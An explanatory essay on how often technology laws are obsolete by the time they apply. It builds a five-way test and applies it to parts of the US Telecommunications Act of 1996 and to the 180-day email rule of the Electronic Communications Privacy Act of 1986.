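# How Often Technology Laws Are Obsolete by the Time They Take Effect

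## What it means for a law to be obsolete when it takes effect

A law is obsolete when it takes effect if, on the first day its duties bind anyone, it misses or wrongly describes the main systems lawmakers wanted it to govern. Officials have to notice a technology, publish a draft, negotiate over it and pass it, and then they usually give firms more time to prepare. Governments risk obsolescence because the technology and the ways people use it keep changing during this process.

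Complaints that law lags behind technology are older than electronics. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) found this image in writing about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, conception outside the body) and the internet. She is wary of it because it treats "law" and "technology" as single things, each at some measurable stage of progress. Most legal rules still work after most inventions. For example, traffic rules written before electric windows still apply to cars that have them. So it helps to ask whether a particular law matched a particular technology on a particular date.

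### Four dates and two intervals

The emergence date is when ordinary users or firms could first obtain the technology. A laboratory demonstration does not count. The reason comes from Bennett Moses, who borrows a definition of technology as anything "by which human capability is extended". Legal problems start when people can do something new, and they can't do it until they can get the technology. The proposal date is the date of the first official draft of the law. The enactment date is when the legislature passes the law, and the application date is when its duties begin to bind people.

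Readers easily confuse the last two. The European Union has a further date between them, the date of applicability, which its aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* An EU regulation usually enters into force on the twentieth day after the EU publishes it. It has legal effects from then on, but nobody necessarily has to obey it until its date of applicability. Headlines about a law "taking effect" may refer to either date, and the gap between them can be years.

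Two intervals follow. The response lag runs from emergence to application. The proposal-to-application time runs from the first official draft to application.

In an invented example, shops in some country can first buy pavement delivery robots in January 2010. In January 2014 the transport ministry publishes a draft law requiring the remote operator of every robot to hold a licence. Parliament passes it in January 2016, and the requirement takes effect in January 2018. The response lag is eight years, counted from when the robots first went on sale and not from a university's demonstration of one in 2006. The proposal-to-application time is four years. By 2018 nearly every robot on the market steers itself and has no remote operator to license. The law is therefore obsolete when it takes effect, because it covers only a few ageing machines.

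If the ministry had waited until early 2017 and hurried a bill through by January 2018, the response lag would still be eight years, but the drafters would have known about the self-steering robots. The response lag measures how long people used a technology without a law made for it. The proposal-to-application time measures how long the technology had to diverge from the proposed text, so it is the more relevant interval for obsolescence on arrival. It overstates the exposure a little, since legislators can amend a draft until they pass it. After enactment, they need a new law or a regulator with delegated power, meaning authority to update the details without going back to the legislature.

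### Speed and ignorance

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this worry the pacing problem. He defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He argues that technology is accelerating, by measures such as the number of transistors on a chip or of DNA sequences in public databases, while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down.

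In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes why American agencies put off making or updating rules, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. Agencies must complete many analyses and internal reviews before they issue a rule, and their lawyers write it expecting a lawsuit. Dickinson adds that a rule tailored to one form of digital deception "may be useless or even counterproductive by the time it takes effect". Unlike most writers on the subject, he thinks general law on fraud and injury already copes and that legislators should stop trying to keep up with technology.

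A rule can become obsolete while officials are still making it, because the technology it covers keeps changing. In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the law scholar Andrew Askland says that regulators who wanted to protect privacy from information technology often wrote rules for "a snapshot of a technology", and the technology then changed until the rules no longer fit it. The robot law was likewise written for the technology of 2014.

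Marchant supports his claims about technology much better than his claims about law, for which he relies largely on expert opinion and on examples that he himself calls anecdotal. Even if both of his trends are real, they are averages, so they are of little use in predicting whether a given law, with a given interval between draft and application, will be obsolete when it takes effect.

Even if parliaments could pass laws overnight, they would face a second difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980 as the dilemma of control. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

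The article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects show only once firms build it into products, sell it widely and people adjust their habits around it. By then companies, workers and customers have a stake in keeping it as it is, and they resist changes to it. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them cut emissions.

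A short response lag doesn't show that a law fits the technology it regulates. Legislating quickly solves the pacing problem but not Collingridge's. A legislature that acted within weeks of a technology's emergence would be guessing about nearly everything that mattered, and it might regulate a version of the technology that never caught on.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that experience refutes the dilemma taken literally, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. Industrial democracies have cut pollution and made flying very safe. Much of that success involved new machines with old kinds of risk. Even when an engine was new, the chemistry of its exhaust was familiar, so regulators could work out the harm before it happened. Control is harder where the cause of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people behave in response, or where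 the technology is a loose bundle of capabilities without clear boundaries.

AI has at least the last two features, and recent work on AI policy applies both ideas to it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the pacing problem alongside the Collingridge dilemma and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, suggests that the dilemma is perhaps most apparent in AI. It describes the EU's response as future-proofing, or writing laws flexibly enough that officials can update them as the technology changes.

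Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma tend to skip his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer systems that tolerate mistakes, and to choose technologies that they can still correct later. A power system of many small plants, for example, is easier to change than one of a few giant plants. His advice was about choosing technologies, but applied to statutes it favours rules that are easy to revise over rules that have to be right the first time.

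### What can go wrong between a rule and a technology

"The law is out of date" can mean several different things, and Bennett Moses sorts them into four problems.

First, a new technology may need its own law because no existing law addresses it. Railways brought dangers to workers and neighbours that older laws had not covered, and governments wrote special statutes for them.

It can also be unclear how an existing law applies to a new technology. Before IVF, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. With IVF they can be two different women, so a rule that gives custody to "the mother" no longer has one clear meaning. In the Tennessee case of *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple fought over frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children, the appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor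 property.

The third problem is poor targeting, where a rule's meaning is clear but it covers the wrong things. Bennett Moses imagines a park that bans vehicles to keep out noise and danger. The ban would stop a silent car that bounced harmlessly off people, but it might not stop a noisy one that hovered over the grass. A real example is the American rule that courts could admit business records as evidence only if they were the original entry. Computers constantly overwrite their entries, so many judges bent the rule to admit printouts.

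Her fourth problem is obsolescence in the strict sense, where the premise behind a rule no longer holds. People may stop doing what the rule regulates. For example, contract law has a rule about when a posted acceptance counts, but most acceptances are now instant. The facts that justified the rule may also change. Some American states once required farmers to fence cattle out if they wanted compensation for trampled crops, on the assumption that fencing large tracts was expensive. Barbed wire then made it cheap. Or enforcement may become too costly, as when drivers buy radar detectors.

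Bennett Moses uses the work of two philosophers to explain why careful drafting cannot always keep a law from becoming obsolete. H. L. A. Hart observed that a word like "vehicle" has a clear core of meaning and uncertain cases at the edge, which a careful drafter can reduce by saying whether bicycles count. Friedrich Waismann observed that something nobody had conceived of can always appear, and no amount of care can prevent that problem. Technology-neutral drafting, which regulates conduct or effects without naming a technique, helps with the technologies drafters already know. For example, a law can require cars to stop within a set distance instead of requiring a particular brake, but it would still be unfair to the maker of a future car that protected people without stopping quickly. Drafters can use more general wording, but a rule as general as "everyone must act so as to preserve human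 life" would give a car maker no guidance.

### A definition of obsolescence

Scholars often call laws obsolete, but few had defined the term. In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Favaretto Salvador (2026) set out to derive a definition from how scholars use the word. In June 2025 he searched four databases in English, Portuguese and Spanish for works that called legal rules "obsolete" or used a close variant, then followed their reference lists until he found no new works. This yielded 62 works from 1930 to 2024, 50 of them from 2000 or later.

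Papers that discuss obsolete laws have different concerns. Fourteen use the word "obsolete" only to argue for reforming one rule. Twelve, many of them from the twentieth century, discuss how to get rid of old statutes that legislatures never repeal. Thirty-six discuss how to delay obsolescence, mostly because the writers think technology now makes laws obsolete too quickly. Some of these writers predict that regulations could be obsolete before they are final.

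Because definitions of obsolescence were rare, Favaretto Salvador compared the cases that the 62 works described. In every case, a change in circumstances had undercut an assumption behind the rule. He therefore defines a rule as obsolete when such a change has made it "less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects". He finds four ways a rule can become obsolete, and more than one can apply to the same rule.

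New technology can make a rule obsolete in several ways. People may obey the rule less, as happened with copyright when the internet made copying easy and hard to police. The rule may also become less effective even though people obey it. American wiretapping law protected messages in transit, so a court found that it did not cover e-mails stored on a computer the Secret Service had seized, and officials could read private mail without breaking that law. A rule's purpose may also expire. An 1872 California provision presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. This spared families from speculation that nobody could settle until blood and DNA tests became available. Finally, the rule may become harmful. Landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", a doctrine that would have blocked air traffic if courts had not dropped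 it after the invention of aircraft.

Favaretto Salvador also separates three ideas that the pacing literature tends to blur. Lag is a process, obsolescence is a condition of a particular rule, and a legal gap is the absence of any rule. In the case of the delivery robots, the country had a gap from 2010, the lag lasted eight years, and the obsolete rule existed only from 2018. If the robots had not changed, the lag would have been just as long, but the rule would have fitted them.

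His review offers useful terms for discussing obsolescence but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. He concedes that he relied on other scholars' accounts, collected no new data, and has no measurable indicators of obsolescence. The accounts are also subject to a selection effect, because people who write about obsolete laws choose laws they consider obsolete. His definition requires a judgement about which social effects are desirable, and honest readers of the same statute can disagree about that.

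### The test

A comparison across many laws needs something that readers can check against dates and documents. The test used here is cruder than Favaretto Salvador's definition for that reason. It takes the law as it stood on its application date, looks at the systems people were then using, and asks which of these descriptions is true:

- (a) the law left out the main new form of the technology;
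- (b) it targeted something that had vanished or had never spread;
- (c) it relied on a number that the technology had already overtaken;
- (d) it used a category whose application only a court could settle;
- (e) it fitted.

A law can fit more than one category. The robot law fits (a) because it did not cover self-steering machines, and it nearly fits (b) because the machines it did cover had almost disappeared.

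These answers only partly match the categories scholars use. Answer (a) corresponds to Bennett Moses's categories of poor targeting, and (d) to her category of uncertainty. Answer (d) is a milder finding than the three before it, because the law may turn out to fit well once a court has ruled. Answer (b) is broader than Favaretto Salvador's use of "obsolete", which he reserves for rules undone by unforeseen change, because (b) includes laws about technologies that never took off, which rested on a bad forecast from the start. The difference hardly matters to a firm reading such a law on its application date.

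The test also does not measure whether people obey the law or whether the law does harm, which are two of Favaretto Salvador's four pathways. A law can be bad despite fitting its technology exactly, or somewhat useful despite fitting it badly. Deciding which version of a technology is the "main" one also takes some judgement in markets where two versions are about equally common.

Each law is assessed on the same question again five years after its application date. A law that fitted on the first day but no longer fits is an example of late obsolescence. Better forecasting would have helped the robot law, but a law that becomes obsolete later needs someone with the power to revise it. Laws that began to apply less than five years ago have been assessed only once.

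Five years is an arbitrary line, and some laws become obsolete just beyond it. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to grade areas with too much ozone by how far they exceeded the federal limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and set stricter duties for worse grades. The same act required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years. A check in 1995 would have found nothing wrong, but in 1997 the agency changed both the level of the limit and the way of measuring it, and the grades in the statute no longer matched the limit.

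## The US Telecommunications Act of 1996

President Bill Clinton signed the *Telecommunications Act of 1996* on 8 February 1996, and most of it took effect that day. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, had to write the detailed rules, many of them within six months. Technology therefore had little time to change between Congress's vote and the date the law took effect. But the Act combines quite different laws, which aged so differently that a single judgment of the whole Act would be useless.

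### The industries Congress had in mind

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and treated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. AT&T owned most of the network for the next half century. Under a 1982 antitrust settlement, it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional "Bell" companies in 1984. The Bells kept their local monopolies, but the settlement barred them from most long-distance service. A separate federal ban kept telephone companies out of cable television in their own territories. A typical household therefore bought local calls from one company, long-distance calls from another and television from a third.

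Congress wanted communications companies to compete in each other's markets. According to the FCC's *Modernizing Unbundling and Resale Requirements in an Era of Next-Generation Networks* (2021), established local companies held more than 99% of the local voice market before the Act.

Congress drafted the law at almost exactly the time the web arrived. House members introduced an early version, the *National Communications Competition and Information Infrastructure Act of 1993*, in November of that year, a few months after the release of Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. The 1994 House report on the *National Communications Competition and Information Infrastructure Act of 1994* shows that its drafters foresaw fast data connections. They hoped for "a switched, broadband telecommunications network" that would carry voice, data and video to everybody, which was essentially a better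 telephone system. The House passed the bill, but it died in the Senate.

Senators started again with a new bill, S. 652, in March 1995, three months after Netscape released its browser. About one in seven American adults was online that year, usually through a telephone line and a service such as America Online. The Act took effect ten months after S. 652 was introduced and a little over two years after the 1993 bill, which was quick for a major American statute.

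### Leasing the telephone network

A newcomer could not afford to run its own wire to every house, so in section 251 Congress made the established companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices based on cost. These parts included the copper "loop" between the telephone exchange and the home. Congress left the list of parts to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had to consider whether lack of access to each one would impair a rival's ability to offer service.

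The FCC set lease prices at what the most efficient current equipment would cost, which was well below what the incumbents had spent. So incumbents wanted a short list of network parts they had to lease, new entrants wanted a long one, and they went to court. The first dispute was over who could set the pricing method. According to the Justice Department's brief in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. USTA*, an appeals court struck down parts of the FCC's first order in 1997, and in 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority to set the method.

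The list itself fared worse. The D.C. Circuit's *US Telecom Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2004), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts three attempts:

- In 1996 the FCC treated any rise in a rival's costs, however small, as impairment. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1999, partly because the agency had ignored whether the rival could build the part or buy it elsewhere.
- In 1999 the FCC required a "material" effect. The D.C. Circuit rejected that in 2002, because the FCC had not separated the costs that every newcomer faces from those due to natural monopoly. A new bakery also has higher costs than an old one, and nobody makes the old one share its ovens.
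- In 2003 the FCC tried again and left many of the decisions to state regulators. The court held that it could not hand over that power and wrote, "Again, regrettably, much of the resulting work is unlawful."

The FCC adopted a fourth version at the end of 2004, and it survived. By then cable companies were selling internet access and some telephone service, and incumbents were laying fibre. The FCC had already exempted most fibre loops in 2003, reasoning that companies would not build lines they had to share, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. In 2005 the FCC released the telephone company Qwest from leasing duties in parts of Omaha, where the cable company Cox had built a competing network. In 2020 the agency ended many of the remaining duties but kept some, including leases of basic copper loops in less densely populated areas. That order took effect on 8 February 2021, 25 years to the day after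 Clinton signed the Act.

Section 251 fit the technology when it took effect, because nearly every American telephone ran over an incumbent's copper wire. But nobody knew which parts of its network an incumbent had to lease until judges had said what "impair" meant, so the section falls into category (d) of the five-way test, for questions that only a court could settle. It was still in that category in February 2001, when the Supreme Court had thrown out the first list of parts and the second was under challenge. The section became obsolete later, but the FCC could manage this because Congress had also given it the power to stop enforcing requirements it judged unnecessary.

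### Selling long distance

Section 271 let a Bell company sell long-distance service to its local customers once it had opened its local network to rivals. The company had to prove this state by state against a 14-item checklist, which included leasing loops to rivals, giving them access to emergency calling, and listing their customers in the white pages. Congress gave the FCC 90 days to decide each application and forbade it to lengthen or shorten the checklist.

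The FCC turned down the Bell companies' early applications to offer long-distance service. It approved one for the first time in December 1999, for Bell Atlantic in New York, and approved the last in December 2003, for Qwest in Arizona. By early 2006, two of the Bells had bought AT&T and MCI, the long-distance companies they had waited years to compete with.

Long distance was also disappearing as a separate purchase. An FCC report of February 2005 lists cable companies selling unlimited local and national calls over internet technology for $35 to $40 a month. Mobile phones had the same effect, and the Act had made this easier by classing long-distance calls on the Bells' mobile networks as "incidental" and exempting them from the approval process.

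Section 271 gets answer (e), "it fitted," for both 1996 and 2001. In 2001, most households still chose a separate long-distance company, and the FCC had approved Bell applications in only a handful of states. The section became obsolete within the next five years, but this did little damage because its purpose was to offer the Bells a reward, which they had collected everywhere by the end of 2003.

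### Open video systems

The telephone companies' entry into television went much less well. In 1992 the FCC created "video dialtone", which let a telephone company carry other firms' television programmes over its lines as a common carrier. On 16 January 1996, Bell Atlantic (1996) announced that 200 volunteers were starting the final phase of a video dialtone test in Dover Township, New Jersey. Three weeks later Congress abolished the video dialtone rules and replaced them with section 653, on "open video systems". In return for exemption from many of a cable company's duties, an operator had to carry other companies' channels on fair terms. If demand exceeded capacity, it could choose the programming on only a third of its channels. The FCC had ten days to approve or reject each application.

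Open video systems looked like a sound idea at first. The FCC (1996) based its paperwork estimates on ten operators. In June, Bell Atlantic said the agency had "done the right thing for consumers and programmers", and in October it applied to run its 384-channel Dover network as an open video system. The FCC approved the application within days. The FCC's *Archived Filings for Certification of Open Video Systems*, which runs to late 2003, contains no other application from a Bell company.

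Next TV's *'Open Video Systems' A Turn Off*, written about ten years after the Act, reports that the FCC had by then approved 96 certifications and denied two, while two more had been withdrawn. The FCC's *Current Filings for Certification of Open Video Systems* adds 17 approvals between 2007 and 2022, 11 of them for one rural telephone company in Minnesota. The total of at least 113 overstates the policy's success, because operators filed separately for each area. BroadbandConnect alone accounts for 26 approvals, most of them for single counties in Maryland. The number of customers is a better measure. Botein (2006), in *Open video systems*, called the scheme "a flop" and put that number at 60,000 after five years, apparently falling.

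The big telephone companies told Next TV they had two reasons for avoiding open video systems. An appeals court had ruled in 1999 that cities could still require open video operators to get a local franchise, and the companies feared having to give up two-thirds of their channels. The second fear seems exaggerated, since an executive at RCN, which ran open video systems in nine cities, said no programmer had ever asked to buy space. When AT&T and Verizon started building television networks in the mid-2000s, they asked Congress for a new law giving them much the same freedoms.

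The section falls under (b), a law aimed at something that never spread, in both 1996 and 2001. It was obsolete on arrival, but the pacing problem was not the cause. Telephone-company television hardly existed outside trials when Congress wrote the section, and nothing overtook it. Congress had made a bad forecast about a business. The rules are still in the FCC's regulations.

### Telecommunications or information

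The mismatch that caused the most trouble came from two definitions. A "telecommunications service" is offered to the public for a fee and carries information between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" lets users store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information by means of telecommunications. Providers of telecommunications services have the duties of common carriers, and providers of information services do not. Congress took this distinction from older rules. In 1980 the FCC had separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services that added computing, so that it could regulate telephone lines and leave data processing alone. The AT&T settlement used similar categories.

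The split worked well for the internet of 1996, when customers dialled an internet provider over an ordinary telephone line. The telephone company sold the call, which was telecommunications, and the internet provider, usually a separate company with its own bill, sold e-mail and web access, which was an information service.

With broadband, one company sold the line and the internet access together for one price. Cable companies began selling it widely in the late 1990s. By June 2004, according to the FCC, 18.5 million subscribers used cable modems and 10.8 million used DSL, which runs over telephone wires. The Act's definitions do not clearly settle whether such a company sells a telecommunications service, an information service, or both. A good argument for telecommunications service is that most customers want their provider to carry data to and from websites that other people run, which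 is transmission, and that Congress defined the term "regardless of the facilities used". A good argument for information service is that internet access gives people a capability to retrieve and store information. Section 230 of the same Act also mentions an "information service" that "provides access to the Internet", though Congress wrote that definition for a different purpose.

In 2000 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that cable internet included a telecommunications service. In March 2002 the FCC ruled that it involved "no separate offering of telecommunications service". Brand X, a small internet provider that wanted access to the cable lines, challenged the FCC's ruling. It won in the Ninth Circuit but lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court in 2005. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, compared cable internet to a car, which a dealer sells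 as a single product. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers is plainly offering delivery. The majority found the statute ambiguous and applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law without deciding whether it was the best one.

This left the FCC free to change its mind, and net neutrality gave it a reason to. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for priority. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on companies it had itself placed outside that category. The sequence then went as follows:

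- In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as telecommunications and adopted net neutrality rules.
- In December 2017, under President Trump, it voted to reverse this, in an order that took effect in 2018.
- In April 2024, under President Biden, it voted to restore the 2015 position.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two orders as reasonable, although, as Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* points out, they were complete opposites. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected the third order in *In re MCP No. 185*, holding that broadband companies offer only an "information service" and that the FCC could not regulate mobile broadband as a common-carrier service.

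Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) describes the ruling as possibly the last court chapter of a "20-year saga". The groups that had defended the rules said in August 2025 that they would not go to the Supreme Court. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws stay in effect, so customers' protections now depend partly on where they live.

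The Act's split between carrying data and processing it gets answer (e) for February 1996, because it fitted dial-up. The answer for February 2001 is (d). Most people online still used dial-up, but broadband was growing fast, and the Ninth Circuit had already ruled on how to classify it, in a decision the Supreme Court would later set aside. The split therefore became obsolete late, though a stricter grader could fairly give (d) from the start, since the drafters wanted to promote broadband and it went on sale within months. Technology-neutral drafting did not prevent this, because Congress avoided naming any kind of wire but still assumed that carrying data and processing it were separate products.

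### Section 230

Section 230 also dealt with the internet, and it was drafted the fastest of these parts. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable as a publisher for posts on its forums, which it did not screen. In May 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy, which did screen its bulletin boards, was responsible for a post accusing a brokerage of fraud. Under these rulings, companies were safer if they moderated nothing. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a fix that summer, and it became law about six months later.

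Under section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided, and a service does not become liable by removing material in good faith. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so Congress addressed online services' copyright liability in a separate statute in 1998. The same title of the Act also banned indecent material online, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997 on free-speech grounds.

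Google, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok did not exist in 1996, but Section 230 easily covers them because it applies to any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Liability depends on who created the content, a distinction that still works for social media because users write the posts, as they did on bulletin boards. The answer is (e) for both 1996 and 2001.

People disagree about whether section 230 still does good. Mike Masnick, whose articles appear under Techdirt's *section 230* heading, values it because judges can dismiss bad cases early, before legal costs pile up, and because responsibility stays with the person who wrote the post. Opponents want to end the law. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) attacks a speech by the actor at an event where Senator Dick Durbin called for it to expire. Critics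 argue that a bulletin board in 1995 displayed what people posted, while today's platforms pick out posts for each user and design their products to hold attention, which they think a law about hosting should not protect. Defenders answer that publishers have always chosen what to show, so this is the activity Congress meant to protect.

Judges have moved some way towards the critics. In 2024 the Third Circuit appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to her, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, in a case that lets thousands of lawsuits against social media companies continue. Techdirt complains that this ends the early dismissal of lawsuits that made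 the law useful. In Congress, the House has passed a children's online safety bill, but key senators oppose it because they think it does too little to hold the big companies to account, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

These disputes are mostly about harm, which the five-way test does not measure, but the Third Circuit's ruling is also relevant to fit. If recommendations are the platform's own speech, section 230 does not cover the feature that most distinguishes modern platforms from bulletin boards. Other appeals courts have disagreed, and the Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023, so a check made today would give answer (d).

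## The US email privacy law of 1986

Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) ten years before the Telecommunications Act, when few Americans used email. Its privacy rules suited email for well over a decade. Then people began storing their mail differently, and one of the law's central rules, which is still in the statute, stopped making sense.

ECPA updated the Wiretap Act of 1968, which protected telephone calls but covered only communications that a person could hear and that a common carrier transmitted. In 1984 Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the act covered email. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the Justice Department answered that federal law protected electronic messages only where people could reasonably expect privacy, and that this was not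 always clear. Leahy called the existing law "hopelessly out of date".

The Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a list of the law's documents, starts with a House bill of 1 October 1984. Identical House and Senate bills followed in September 1985. President Ronald Reagan signed the Act on 21 October 1986, and it took effect 90 days later, on 19 January 1987, so the proposal-to-application time was at most 27 months. CompuServe had sold email to owners of home computers since 1979, so the response lag was a little over seven years. The bill moved quickly partly because it had wide support, including from the American Civil Liberties Union, AT&T and IBM. The Justice Department favored it because it also lengthened the list of crimes for which police could tap telephones.

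### The 180-day rule

According to the Senate report, the sender of an email typed a message into a terminal, which sent it over a telephone line to an email company's computer. The message waited there in a "mail box" until the recipient dialled in and collected it. If the recipient was not a subscriber, the company could print the message and post it. People generally did not think of the company's computer as a place to keep messages, although providers held copies, usually for about three months, in case the system failed.

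The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to reform ECPA, traced the 180-day rule to the scarce computer storage of 1986, when users could not keep many messages. A message still on a provider's computer after 180 days, about twice as long as providers normally kept copies, looked abandoned.

The law set two levels of protection. If a message had been in "electronic storage" with an email provider for 180 days or less, the government needed a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. For older messages, the government could use a warrant without notifying the customer. If it did notify the customer, it could instead use a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval in advance, or a court order that was easier to get than a warrant. In 1986 such an order required only reason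 to believe that the messages were relevant to a legitimate inquiry, although Congress later made the standard stricter. Investigators could also get permission to delay the notice.

The lower level also covered "remote computing services", which stored or processed data for customers. In 1986 those customers were mostly businesses. Hospitals, for example, kept medical files in off-site data banks, and companies sent their records to bigger computers for processing.

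This protection was a gain for privacy in 1986, though it looks weak now. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that a bank customer could not object when the government got his records from the bank. The Senate committee worried that the same reasoning would leave email on a company's computer with no constitutional protection. It modelled the new rules on a law Congress had passed to protect bank records.

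### Messages in transit and messages in storage

The first part of ECPA extended the wiretap law to email in transit, and the second, usually called the Stored Communications Act, covered email stored on a provider's computer. A raid on a games publisher led to a dispute over where one part ended and the other began.

Steve Jackson Games of Austin, Texas, ran an electronic bulletin board called Illuminati, whose 365 users could also send one another private email. Secret Service agents suspected an employee of helping to distribute a file copied from a telephone company. On 1 March 1990 they seized the computer that ran the board, with 162 unread private messages on its disk. The agency denied reading or deleting the mail, but the trial court found that its agents, or people working for it, had done both.

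The company and four people who used the board for private email argued on appeal that seizing a message before it reaches its reader is intercepting it. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. United States Secret Service* (1994). The judges held that an interception has to happen while the message is moving, and that Congress had included storage in its definition of telephone communications but not in its definition of electronic ones. The distinction mattered because the wiretap rules are much stricter. A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, covers only certain crimes and requires officers to avoid listening to irrelevant conversations. Victims of an illegal interception could also claim at least $10,000.

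Favaretto Salvador counts this case as an example of obsolescence, quoting an account in which the court decided that stored email "is not protected communication". That account gets the outcome wrong. The trial court had already held that the Secret Service broke the second part of the Act and awarded each individual plaintiff $1,000, and the agency did not challenge that ruling on appeal. So the case is better evidence that ECPA worked, three years after it took effect, on a system much like the one its drafters had described.

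On the five-way test, ECPA gets answer (e), "it fitted", for both January 1987 and January 1992. But the raid exposed a weakness. An email may spend years in storage after a few seconds in transit, so the weaker rules for stored messages apply to it for nearly all of its life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015), investigators came to rely less on live interception and more on getting stored messages from providers.

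### When people stopped deleting their mail

Hotmail put email on the web in 1996. Messages stayed on the company's computers, and users read them through a browser. But free accounts held only a few megabytes, so users had to keep deleting messages. In April 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, about 500 times what Hotmail offered, and encouraged people to archive messages instead of deleting them. Its competitors soon raised their limits.

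After that, a year-old message on a server was no more abandoned than a year-old letter in a desk drawer. Police needed a warrant to search the drawer however old the letter was, but the statute let them obtain the email without one after 180 days.

Webmail also made it harder to apply the definition of "electronic storage", which covers temporary storage on the way to the recipient and storage for backup. Unopened mail clearly qualified, but courts disagreed about mail that the recipient had read. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*, the Ninth Circuit held that a copy left on the server after the user had downloaded the message was a backup, so the stronger protection applied. In *United States v. Weaver*, a district court considered Hotmail messages that the user had read but never downloaded. The judge reasoned that Microsoft's copy could not be a backup because it was the only copy. On that reading,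 police could use a subpoena to get a message that its owner had opened the day before. Kerr (2004) wrote in *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* that courts, legislators and scholars had struggled to make sense of the statute.

As with the Telecommunications Act's split between carrying data and processing it, Congress had separated companies that delivered messages from companies that stored data, and then one company did both in one product. A check in 2004 would have given answer (c) for the 180-day limit, which technology had made outdated, and (d) for opened mail, since only a court could say which rule applied. The second check, at five years, fell in 1992, too early to catch these problems.

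Some of the Act's mismatches gave email more protection than older technology had. The Department of Justice (2015) complained to Congress that investigators could use a subpoena to get a list of the numbers someone had called, but needed a court order or a warrant to get the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Civil investigators could get neither, so they could not obtain this email information.

Most of the Act aged better than its rules on storage. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have held that it covers text messages, private social media posts and private YouTube videos, among other things. Congress defined the services in general terms, so courts could apply the Act to products that did not exist in 1986, but they could not adapt the fixed 180-day threshold in the same way.

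### How a court and prosecutors worked around the text

Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold Enzyte, an herbal supplement that supposedly enlarged men's erections. In October 2004, while investigating him for fraud, the government asked his internet provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future email without telling him. It then obtained about 27,000 messages with a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order that May. Warshak learned of this a year later.

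In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the government should have had a warrant to get Warshak's email from his internet provider. The court reasoned that an internet provider is like a post office or a telephone company, and people don't give up their privacy by letting one carry their messages. It ruled ECPA unconstitutional to the extent that the law allowed the government to take email without a warrant. But because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith, the court let the evidence stand and upheld Warshak's convictions, though it ordered the trial court to reconsider his sentence.

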